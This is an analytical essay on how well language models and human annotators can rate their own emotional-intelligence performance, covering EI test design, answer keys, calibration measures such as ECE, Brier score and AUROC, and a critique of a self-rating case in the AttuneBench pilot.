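# Whether language models can judge their own emotional intelligence: self-rating cases, calibration and bias

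## Emotional-intelligence tests and the four kinds of self-rating

Emotional intelligence (EI) is the ability to perceive, understand, use and manage one's own emotions and other people's. Psychologists have tested people for it since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have given the same tests, and similar new ones, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One reason is that people bring their troubles to these systems. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults had used a language model for mental health advice.

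In most tests, the rater and the one being rated are different. A self-rating case is an item where they are the same. For example, a model may grade a reply it wrote, or a person may have to predict a set of ratings that turn out to be their own. The worry is that the rater knows too much or has a reason to be kind. How far this worry holds depends on the kind of self-rating, and people tend to treat several kinds as one.

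### The four branches of emotional intelligence

The standard account comes from the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who proposed the concept in 1990 and by 1997 had divided it into four areas of problem solving, or "branches". Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, restate them with many more skills under each. Everyday examples are easy to find:

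- Perceiving emotion: noticing that a friend who says she is fine is speaking more flatly than usual.
- Using emotion to help thought: realising that you are in a gloomy mood this evening, and so checking a contract for mistakes instead of planning a party.
- Understanding emotion: knowing that someone whose partner has just left may feel relief and grief within the same hour, and anger a week later.
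- Managing emotion: letting that friend talk, and not telling her on the first night that she is better off.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the second branch. According to *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, it overlaps so much with the others, both in concept and in test data, that many researchers now use only three branches. Mayer and his co-authors have kept all four but renamed the second "connecting emotions". Tests for language models often cover only some of the branches. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), an early benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models), tests only understanding, because Paech considers it the branch best suited to a model that handles only text.

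### Ability tests and trait questionnaires

Psychologists measure EI in two ways. An ability test sets problems with right and wrong answers. *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence* (O'Connor, Hill and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of choosing whether someone might feel sadness, excitement, nervousness or all of these before a job interview. A trait questionnaire asks respondents to describe themselves, typically by rating how well a statement about their emotional habits or skills fits them. Ability tests measure what people can do at their best, while trait questionnaires measure what they usually do, or believe they do. *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* reports that the two kinds of score correlate only at about 0.20 to 0.40 in people, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

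For testing people, O'Connor and colleagues recommend that a non-expert with no particular preference start with a self-report trait questionnaire, because these tend to be more reliable and to relate better to how people fare in life and work. They concede that people are not always good judges of their own emotional abilities, and that job applicants can fake a flattering profile. Mayer and colleagues consider self-estimates invalid as a measure of ability. They argue that people don't know what good emotional reasoning involves, so they judge their own from general self-confidence, self-esteem and wishful thinking.

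Two early papers on benchmarks for models reject self-report. Paech lists "self-rating of abilities" among the features of human tests that suit language models poorly, alongside picture questions and feedback from colleagues. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls self-report "not suitable" for evaluating models and uses ability tests instead. Neither paper argues the point, but the reason is probably that self-report doesn't meet the requirements for a good benchmark. Paech wants a test that is difficult to game and has answers a program can score objectively. A self-rating questionnaire is neither, because a model can claim any skill it likes.

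Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that observable competence is the best thing to measure because these systems lack subjective experience. The premise is more contentious than the conclusion, which doesn't really need it, because a respondent with a rich inner life can still be wrong about how well it comforts people, as humans regularly are. It is also hard to keep self-assessment out altogether. Even EQ-Bench has the model criticise its first answer and revise it.

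### Where the right answer comes from

An ability test needs an answer key, and for questions about feelings somebody has to decide what goes into it.

One way to set the correct answers for a test is to average the answers of a crowd. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asked 541 students to divide ten points among four emotions for each of forty short stories. In one story, a girl's model aeroplane falls from the sky, and she then finds a part that she could improve. The students' average answer, which became the correct one, was 3.56 points for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. A test-taker who sees more in the story than the average student does therefore loses points. Paech suspects that this pulls high scores towards the human average, and notes the odd result that Curie, a small and early OpenAI model,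 scored 102 on a scale where 100 is the human average, barely behind the much stronger GPT-3.5.

The usual alternative is to rely on experts. The best-known ability test, the MSCEIT (named after Mayer, Salovey and Caruso), originally gave credit in proportion to expert agreement, so an answer chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 of a point. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, replaced this with a panel of eight psychologists who consulted manuals of research findings, argued over their disagreements and dropped items when no clear answer emerged. This makes the answer key clearer, but it also leaves out situations on which informed people still disagree, and these make up a good deal of emotional life.

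Test designers can also decide the right answers themselves, as Paech did, or with a few colleagues. For the half of EmoBench that asks what to do or say, four annotators spread points over the options and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement). But four people can agree on a wrong answer. In one EmoBench question, a man's best friend jokes that the man is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Sabour and colleagues favour a gentle joke in return. The models tended to pick an apology and a promise to improve. That response is stiff but not absurd, and the better answer surely depends on the friend.

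That suggests asking the person concerned. In AttuneBench, the answer key is the participant's own report of what they felt and which reply they preferred. No outside expert has better access to someone's feelings, but psychologists tried a version of this method, called "target scoring", decades ago and dropped it. Mayer and colleagues explain that it suits only some questions about emotion and that some people respond idiosyncratically. It is also unclear whether the same person would give the same report a week later.

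None of these keys can be used to score a freely written reply, because there are too many good ones. A judge has to score the reply or pick the better of two. The judge may be a person, but is often another language model because that costs less. The score then reflects the judge's own limits and biases as well as the quality of the reply.

### What a high score leaves open

In 2024, Sabour and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tried, scored slightly below the average person on their questions. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five published ability tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025: two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1), Microsoft's Copilot 365, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times,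 in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

| Test | Task | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Work out which emotion fits a situation | A theory of how people appraise events | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Cue patterns from theory and earlier studies | 85% | 67% |
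| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts after a setback at work | Research on coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to handle another person's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the result showed that models had outscored the average test-taker by a wide margin on tidy multiple-choice questions about emotion. However, the human figures come from older samples, mostly of students, and the complete questions for three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The tests also cover only two of the four branches, understanding and managing emotions.

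The more important gap for self-rating is that Schlegel and colleagues counted only correct answers. Two models could each get 81 questions out of 100 right, with one equally sure of every answer and the other sure of most of its right answers but flagging most of its wrong ones as doubtful. Their scores would be identical, but anyone relying on them for advice would much prefer the second. Checking one model against another wouldn't help much either, because the six models agreed strongly on which items they got right (an intraclass correlation of 0.88) and so presumably shared many of their mistakes.

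### Four ways to rate oneself

Suppose Dana's partner moves out on a Sunday. On Tuesday Dana writes, "I'm fine, honestly. I've cleaned the whole flat twice." Whoever replies could give four different kinds of self-rating.

A human annotator, rather than a model, may end up predicting their own earlier answers. Say Dana sent that message to a chatbot as a participant in a study, and noted after each turn what she felt and what sort of reply she wanted. Months later the researchers hire her as an annotator, hand her an anonymous transcript that happens to be her own, and ask what the participant felt. They score her predictions against her original notes. She might do well because she remembers, or do badly without misreading anybody because she now sees that week differently. This could happen with a benchmark such as AttuneBench, whose key consists of the participants' own ratings, if a participant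 later annotated the same conversations.

A model may state its confidence in an answer. Given Dana's message and a list of emotions, for example, it might pick grief over relief, anger and boredom, and put its chance of being right at 90%. Researchers can test whether such confidence is reasonable by checking a few hundred answers, rather than just one, against a reliable answer key.

A model may describe its skills, for example by giving itself six out of seven on a trait questionnaire for noticing what people leave unsaid. This is self-rating in a looser sense, because the model isn't judging a particular answer or reply. Checking the rating would require observing the model's behavior across many conversations like Dana's.

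A model may also score its own reply. For example, it writes a message to Dana and then, as judge, gives the message a six for empathy. It can do this from the text alone, without a memory or a general picture of itself. But even if it doesn't favour its own work, it will probably apply the same taste in grading that it applied in writing. The natural check is to ask other people, above all Dana, what they think of the reply.

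These ratings require different knowledge, which is the main reason to expect that accuracy at one won't carry over to another. Dana needs a good memory or steady feelings. To state its confidence accurately, a model has to distinguish the questions that are hard for it. To describe its skills correctly, it needs accurate information about its own habits, and to score its own reply, it needs a standard that other people share. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated when it states 90% confidence, yet give full marks to a poor reply, such as a numbered list of coping strategies for Dana.

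Lv and colleagues tested nine models on questions with fixed answers and in open emotional dialogue, where they ranked the models by head-to-head comparisons. GPT-5 came second on the fixed questions in both English and Chinese. In dialogue it came eighth in English and last in Chinese, partly because it would briefly acknowledge a feeling and then list solutions. Kimi-K2 did clearly worse than GPT-5 on the fixed questions but came first in English dialogue. Lubrano and colleagues also found that model rankings on recognising emotion, predicting preferences and writing replies were largely independent of one another.

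This evidence is about emotional skills and bears only indirectly on self-ratings. But if a model's skills vary this much, a single self-description is unlikely to be right about all of them. Had GPT-5 called itself highly emotionally intelligent, it would have been right about the questions and wrong about the conversations. Some models might still have a general ability to judge themselves accurately in every area. People and models differ even more than these skills do. If Dana fails to match her own notes, that reflects her memory and mood and gives no reason to trust or distrust a model's 90%.

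## How the accuracy of a self-rating is measured

To check whether a model's confidence is reasonable, a researcher needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks could easily collect both. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models. They also warn that "confidence" can mean a number the model writes or the probability it assigns internally to the words of its answer, and that one can be accurate when the other is not. Users normally see only the written number.

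Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions about what characters in short stories feel. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with 70% confidence, and 26 of them are right. Its average confidence is 82%, and its accuracy is 71%.

### Overconfidence and calibration error

Overconfidence is the simplest measure:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.82 − 0.71 = 0.11

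This measure is weak because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 37 of the 40 answers at 70% had been right, instead of 26, the model's accuracy would have been 82%, the same as its average confidence. Its measured overconfidence would have been zero, even though it was 15 points overconfident on one group of answers and more than 22 points underconfident on the other.

Language models are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die. When a guess had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34%, but only about 10% of guesses were correct. When it had to fall within twenty years, their average confidence was 81%, and 92% of guesses were correct. An overconfidence figure therefore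 depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the model.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or "bins", by confidence, and takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring its direction. The ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

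For the original 100 answers, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. It equals the overconfidence because the model was too sure in both groups. In the altered version, with 37 right, the ECE is 0.18 and the overconfidence is zero. Michael and colleagues report both figures because the ECE doesn't show whether a model is too sure or too cautious.

The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. The choice is obvious when a model uses only two confidence levels, but when it uses the whole scale, the researcher has to decide. Putting all the answers of the altered version in one wide bin would lower its ECE from 0.18 to zero, because the errors would cancel again. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify such choices.

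A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero even if its confidence ratings don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 71% of questions right and rates its confidence at 71% every time, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but the ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes each answer separately, so it needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance from the stated confidence:

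Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81. In the example, the fifteen wrong answers at 90% make up more than half of the total of 21.8. Dividing that total by 100 gives a score of 0.218. A model can expect its best score only by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the score hard to manipulate.

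One can split the score into three parts, as Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain in their review of methods for studying human confidence:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059 here. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, here 0.0145. It differs from the ECE because the gaps are squared. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall 71%. The groups were right 75% and 65% of the time, which gives a resolution of 0.0024. This is about 1% of the maximum, 0.2059, which a model would reach if its confidence ratings perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

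Now suppose someone corrects the model's confidence after the fact, replacing every 90% with 75% and every 70% with 65%. The following table compares the result with two other models that give the same 100 answers. One always says 71%. The other is certain about every answer and always correct about whether it is right. (The last column, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.)

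| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 70%, as given | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Corrected to 75% or 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.56 |
| Always 71% | 0 | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.50 |
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The correction makes calibration perfect, at least on these 100 questions, but the Brier score is barely better than if the model had given 71% as its confidence every time. Its confidence still barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Fifteen of its 29 mistakes are among the 60 answers with higher confidence. A user who discarded the other 40 would lose 26 right answers along with 14 wrong ones, and accuracy would rise only from 71% to 75%. So when a developer reports that a model is "well calibrated", that is reassuring about its confidence on average but may not help a user judge any particular answer.

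One weakness of the Brier score is that it mixes self-knowledge with accuracy. A model that gets 95% of an easy test right and always says "95%" scores 0.0475, far better than the model in the example, even though it gives every answer the same confidence. Fleming and Lau imagine a person with the opposite profile, who gets 60% of her general-knowledge questions right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her Brier score is a poor 0.262, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could identify all her mistakes.

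### AUROC, or telling right answers from wrong ones

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures only this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the model was more confident in the right one. The AUROC is how often you would win, counting a tie as half a win:

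AUROC = chance that the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × chance of a tie

The example has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which make 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs, the wrong one does in 390, and the two tie in 1,039. Counting each tie as half gives (630 + 519.5) ÷ 2,059, or about 0.56. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1, which Fleming and Lau's imaginary person would get.

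AUROC depends only on the order of the model's ratings, so it doesn't measure whether the numbers themselves are sensible. The model could say 9% and 7% instead of 90% and 70% and still score 0.56. AUROC is therefore worth reporting together with a measure of calibration.

AUROC is also noisy on small tests. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.56 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.67. That range includes 0.5, the chance level, so the model may have no ability to spot its mistakes. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to predict 134 American football games and found an AUROC of 0.55, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Many emotion benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so small differences in AUROC between models mean little.

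Accuracy affects AUROC too. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who is purely guessing. This person's right answers are luck, so no amount of insight could distinguish them from the wrong ones. To allow for this, Fleming and Lau favor a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given their performance on the task. A value of 0.7 means the person's confidence reflects 70% of the available information. The method assumes a statistical model designed for simple perceptual tasks, and I see no strong reason to expect it to fit questions about feelings that have four or more answer options.

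A high AUROC does not necessarily show that a model knows its own abilities. The model may have learned that long stories with mixed feelings are hard for everybody, and lower its confidence on those. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests for this by comparing 20 models to see whether a model that is more confident than another is also more likely to be right. Across six benchmarks, the link between confidence and performance disappeared when items on which all the models agreed were removed. Users may not care where a useful low-confidence warning comes from, but its source matters for whether to call it self-knowledge.

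### When people disagree about the answer

All these measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong, which is often doubtful for emotions. GoEmotions is a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that all the raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments.

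Suppose that 70% of readers call a character hurt and 30% call her angry. A model that answers "hurt" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated to the readers. But if the answer key contains only the majority's choice, that answer is marked correct. Over 100 such stories, the model would have 100% accuracy at 70% confidence, which is an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. To bring the ECE to zero, it would have to report 100% confidence in every answer, even though 30% of readers disagree.

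Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real data, though not about emotions, in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. For each of many pairs of sentences, a hundred people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Baan and colleagues built an ideal predictor whose probabilities exactly matched the shares of these votes. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14.

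Correcting a model's calibration against majority answers can therefore worsen its calibration against individual raters' answers. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made an artificial data set in which one group of cases had the same 70/30 split, and applied a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. The calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority's answers, but it rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against answers drawn from individual raters, because the correction had made the model more certain on the split cases.

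Baan and colleagues suggest comparing the model's probabilities with the raters' shares on each question. One of their measures adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. For the character above, "hurt, 70%; angry, 30%" scores a perfect 0, and "hurt, 90%; angry, 10%" scores 0.2. Estimating the shares takes many raters, but most emotion data sets have only a few.

With few raters, the majority label depends partly on chance. If only three readers judge the character, "angry" will win the vote about 22% of the time, so a model that always gives the more common reading would score 78% on stories like this. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of vote for its benchmark of 4,731 scenarios. Three English instructors judged which of eight emotions each scenario contained. Their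 agreement was only moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, about half of what the four EmoBench annotators reached.

If the key comes from a single randomly chosen reader, the best possible accuracy on such stories falls to 70%. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the general rule:

Lowest possible error on a question = 1 − share of raters who choose the most common answer

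A model can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement between raters is not the ceiling on its accuracy, though people sometimes treat it as one. Two random readers of this story agree only 58% of the time, while a model that answers "hurt" agrees with a random reader 70% of the time.

The rule is simple but hard to apply to real data. For GoEmotions, with the labels grouped into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from about 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The best possible accuracy would then be between about 61% and 74%. A model that scored 71% would be close to the highest of these limits and above the lowest.

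An uncertain key also limits how well any model can appear to know its own mistakes. Suppose readers split 70/30 on all 100 questions in the first example, and the key for each question came from one reader chosen at random. An accuracy of 71% would then be about as good as possible. The expected AUROC would be 0.5 for any model, because no model could tell from a story which reader the researchers had asked. So unless the raters mostly agreed, I would hesitate to conclude from a low AUROC on emotion questions that a model lacks self-knowledge.

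*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to matching a model's confidence to the raters' shares, because the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is correct. If raters make independent mistakes and are right more often than not, the majority of a large crowd is almost certainly right, even if it is only a 70% majority. I think whether the shares are a sensible target depends on whose feelings are being judged. They are sensible for a character in a three-line story, because there is often nothing to find out about her feelings beyond how readers interpret them. But if Dana's partner has just moved out, 70 of 100 onlookers may call her hurt while she reports relief. When her report is the answer key, the onlookers' 70% is a forecast, and it is calibrated only if people in such cases report hurt about 70% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*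 (2026) applies this test to vote shares in general.

The disagreement makes "hurt, 70%" ambiguous. The figure may reflect expected disagreement among readers, or the model's uncertainty about an answer they would all agree on. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, trained a model that names the emotion in a picture and gives a single confidence figure meant to cover both. It makes sense for a user to ask Dana if people would disagree about the message, but a better model might be enough if this one is just bad at reading such messages.

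### Rating a skill as a whole

A model's statement that it is good at empathy is a global self-assessment. There is no single answer to check it against, so the measures above don't apply.

Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots guess what 20 rough sketches depicted, state their confidence in each guess, and afterwards estimate how many they had got right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.93 right on average but estimated 14.40. It still tended to give more confidence to the guesses that were right, with an AUROC of 0.74, not far below the 0.79 for people. The interval for the model was wide, from 0.62 to 0.85, because it had so few right answers.

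An estimated total score can be compared directly with the real one because both are in the same units, but a self-rating of six out of seven for empathy can't be checked this way, since nobody has defined what a six looks like. Fleming and Lau point out that when a single overall rating differs from performance, the cause may be a general reluctance to rate oneself badly or a real inability to judge one's performance, and that one number can't separate them. Michael and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish thinking you are better than you are from thinking you are better than others. "Good at empathy" could be a claim about either ability or rank.

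The usual solution is to collect ratings from many people or many models and ask whether those who rate themselves higher also perform better. The result is a correlation, which is 1 if self-ratings rise in exact step with performance and about 0 if they are unrelated. This removes the problem of units but has several limits:

- It leaves out the general level. If every model overrated itself by two points, the correlation could still be perfect.
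- It needs variety. If every model gives itself a six, there is no correlation to calculate.
- It needs numbers. With nine models, as many as Lv and colleagues compared, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

A correlation also describes the group. Even a strong one leaves room for a particular model to rate its empathy far too high.

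## The annotator who had to predict their own earlier answers

The best-documented self-rating case involves a human annotator. In May 2026, Lubrano and colleagues released AttuneBench, which tests whether language models can predict what people felt and wanted during conversations with a chatbot. To see how well humans do at this task, they gave three annotators seven of the conversations. One annotator had been the participant in one of the seven, so they had to predict the answers they had given weeks earlier.

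Lubrano and colleagues disclosed this, kept the conversation in their results and concluded that the annotator's accuracy on it was not anomalous. Their conclusion is probably true, but the check they report is too weak to show it.

### How AttuneBench gets its answer key

AttuneBench takes its answer key from the participants because, as the developers explain in *Introducing AttuneBench*, only they know what they felt and wanted.

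Eleven native English speakers in the United States held 200 conversations on topics drawn at random from a list of fifty, such as debt, pets and breakups. The researchers asked the participants to talk about their real lives and not to play a role. Each conversation was with one of eight chatbots, and the participant didn't know which. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was used in 119 of them. Most conversations lasted five or six turns.

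Afterwards, the participant went back through the conversation and rated it turn by turn. Suppose Dana had been a participant, and the chatbot had offered a list of coping strategies in reply to her message about cleaning the flat twice. She would first tag any change in her mood, choosing from twenty emotions and rating the strength of each from 1 to 7. Then she would answer a selection of yes-or-no questions about the reply, once for what it did and once for what she would have preferred. For "Did the model try to guide or direct you?", she might put "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

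Next she would write a better version of the reply. Then she would compare the chatbot's original, an alternative written by a model, and her own version two at a time, making four comparisons per turn on questions like "Which feels less dismissive?" At the end she would answer a few questions about the whole conversation.

This adds up to more than 50,000 annotations, but a few people supplied most of them. Three participants contributed 50, 41 and 37 conversations, which together make up 64% of the benchmark, while the least active contributed two.

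The answer key also contains some self-rating, which Lubrano and colleagues don't discuss. Dana wrote one of the three replies she compares, and people who have just rewritten a reply to suit themselves will presumably tend to prefer it. This preference is harmless if the goal is to learn what Dana wanted to hear, but it means a model could score well partly by spotting which reply a human wrote.

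### What the models have to predict

Lubrano and colleagues tested eleven models from seven developers. The models read each conversation and predicted the participant's ratings. Four of the study's measures are relevant to the self-rating case.

Binary HP (human participant) Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no preferences that the model predicts correctly. In the example, a model gets credit for predicting that Dana did not want to be directed. The models' scores ranged from 0.767 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.827 for Mistral Large. All eleven models were better at predicting what participants said the reply had done, which was measured separately.

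Pairwise Accuracy is the share of comparisons between two replies in which the model correctly predicts the one the participant preferred. This was much harder than predicting Binary HP. Opus 4.7 came first with 0.646 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B last with 0.450. The benchmark's public *Leaderboard* lists chance as about 50% for both measures, so three of the eleven models did worse than chance at picking the preferred reply. On Binary HP, though, a person could beat 50% without reading the conversation, just by knowing that hardly anybody wants a chatbot to sound clinical or repeat its advice.

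The other two measures come from the questions about the whole conversation. Q2 asks how clear the participant's emotions were, from "clear and explicitly stated" to "unclear / evolving as I talked". Q3 asks how well the chatbot's replies fitted what the participant needed, from "mostly off-target or intrusive" to "very well-matched and adaptive". Each question has four options and one answer per conversation, so a prediction can only be a match or a mismatch.

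AttuneBench also uses Mistral Large, one of the eleven models it evaluates, as a judge to score the replies those models write. None of the figures for the human annotators depend on this judge.

### The human pilot

For the pilot, Lubrano and colleagues drew seven conversations at random from the 200. The three annotators saw the full transcripts and the three versions of each reply, but were not told which version was the original. They did not see the participants' answers or any information about who the participants were, so their task was close to the models'.

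| Measure | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary HP Accuracy | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| Pairwise Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.722 | 0.631 |
| Q2, clarity of emotions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Q3, fit of the replies | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

On the same conversations, the eleven models averaged 0.804 for Binary HP and 0.542 for Pairwise. The annotators averaged 0.787 and 0.618, so they were slightly worse than the models at predicting what participants wanted in a reply and somewhat better at predicting which reply they would choose. Annotator 2 even beat the 0.665 that Lubrano and colleagues got by averaging the best model score on each conversation. But annotator 1 did no better than chance, and seven conversations are too few to conclude much about people in general.

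The annotators also often disagreed with one another. When comparing replies, two annotators gave the same answer only 58% of the time on average, and one pair's agreement was slightly below chance.

Every conversation in the benchmark has a code for its participant. For one of the seven, the code was A00002, which belonged to annotator 3.

Lubrano and colleagues thank members of the annotation team at Pareto AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, for taking part in the data collection, so the participants and the annotators probably came from much the same group. Once the researchers had hired A00002 as an annotator, a self-rating case was more likely than not unless they checked the codes first. A00002 was the participant in 41 of the 200 conversations, so seven conversations drawn at random would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of those 41. If the seven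 came from seven different participants, chosen at random from the eleven, the chance would still be 64%.

### Annotator 3's own conversation

Lubrano and colleagues compare annotator 3's accuracy on this conversation with their accuracy on the other six:

| Measure | Own conversation | Other six |
|---|---|---|
| Binary HP Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.734 |
| Pairwise Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| Q2, clarity of emotions | Match | 4 of 6 |
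| Q3, fit of the replies | No match | 2 of 6 |

(The last two entries in the right-hand column follow from the totals for all seven.)

Annotator 3 predicted their own yes-or-no preferences about seven points better than other people's, but their own choices between replies slightly worse. A five-turn conversation has about twenty such choices, so a gap of 3.6 points is less than one choice. If self-raters knew too much, the left-hand column should be far higher than it is. When asked again weeks later how well the chatbot had met their needs (Q3), annotator 3 chose a different answer.

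Lubrano and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the conversation. First, it "illuminates rater consistency as much as the prediction task itself". They take the mismatches as a sign that participants don't perfectly recall their answers to subjective questions, and that an answer key made of such answers contains some noise. Second, the conversation makes little difference, since they report that removing it shifts annotator 3's average by less than 0.02 on every metric.

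They deserve credit for disclosing the case, since nobody could have found it from the published averages. Many benchmark papers give little information about their human testers. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text, and found that 49 had a human baseline. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the annotators.

The first reason for keeping the conversation is good, but it is also a reason to report the conversation separately. If the pilot is meant to show how well one person can read another, the average shouldn't include a person reading themselves.

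### What the 0.02 check can detect

The published averages are at least consistent. For Binary HP and Pairwise, combining the two columns gives annotator 3's overall scores:

(6 × 0.734 + 0.805) ÷ 7 = 0.744

(6 × 0.636 + 0.600) ÷ 7 = 0.631

A leave-one-out check, which recomputes the scores without the suspect self-rating case, gives averages of 0.734 and 0.636. These differ from the original averages by 0.010 and 0.005, within the limit of 0.02. The average of all three annotators moves by about a third as much, so the comparison between people and models stays the same.

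The trouble is that one case in seven can't move an average very far. In general:

Shift in the average = (score on the suspect case − average of the others) ÷ number of cases

With seven cases, annotator 3's score on their own conversation would have had to differ from their usual score by 0.14 to move the average by 0.02. Any Binary HP score between 0.594 and 0.874 would therefore have passed. The upper end is above 0.853, the average of the best model on each conversation. For Pairwise, the range runs from 0.496 to 0.776, or from about chance to above the best annotator's score. The check would have given the same result whether annotator 3 had remarkable insight into their own preferences or none.

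A leave-one-out check is the right way to find out whether a suspect case affects the headline score, but a poor way to find out whether the case is unusual, especially as the number of cases grows. If the pilot had covered all 200 conversations and annotator 3 had got everything right on one of them and everything wrong on the rest, removing that one would have moved the average by only 0.005. Lubrano and colleagues use the check in the text to test the effect on the score, but list the case as "not anomalous" in their summary of limitations.

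The claim that every metric moves by less than 0.02 is also wrong. Annotator 3 matched the participant's answer to Q2 in five of seven conversations, including their own. Excluding their own leaves four of six, which lowers the score from 0.714 to 0.667. On Q3 they matched two of the seven, but not their own, so excluding it raises the score from 0.286 to 0.333. Both shifts are about 0.048, more than twice the stated limit.

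Neither question could have met the limit. When each conversation counts as either right or wrong, removing one of seven changes the average by at least 1/42, or 0.024, unless all seven had the same result. Lubrano and colleagues probably had the main metrics in mind, since they then say that the "headline numbers" are not meaningfully affected. That is correct for Binary HP and Pairwise.

Another of the pilot's questions, Q1, asks what the participant was looking for in the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent, and allows up to two answers. To score it, Lubrano and colleagues divide the number of goals that both the annotator and the participant chose by the number that at least one of them chose. With at most two goals each, the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Annotator 3 averaged 0.071 over the seven conversations, a total of 0.5, so they must have scored 1/2 on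 one conversation and 0 on the other six.

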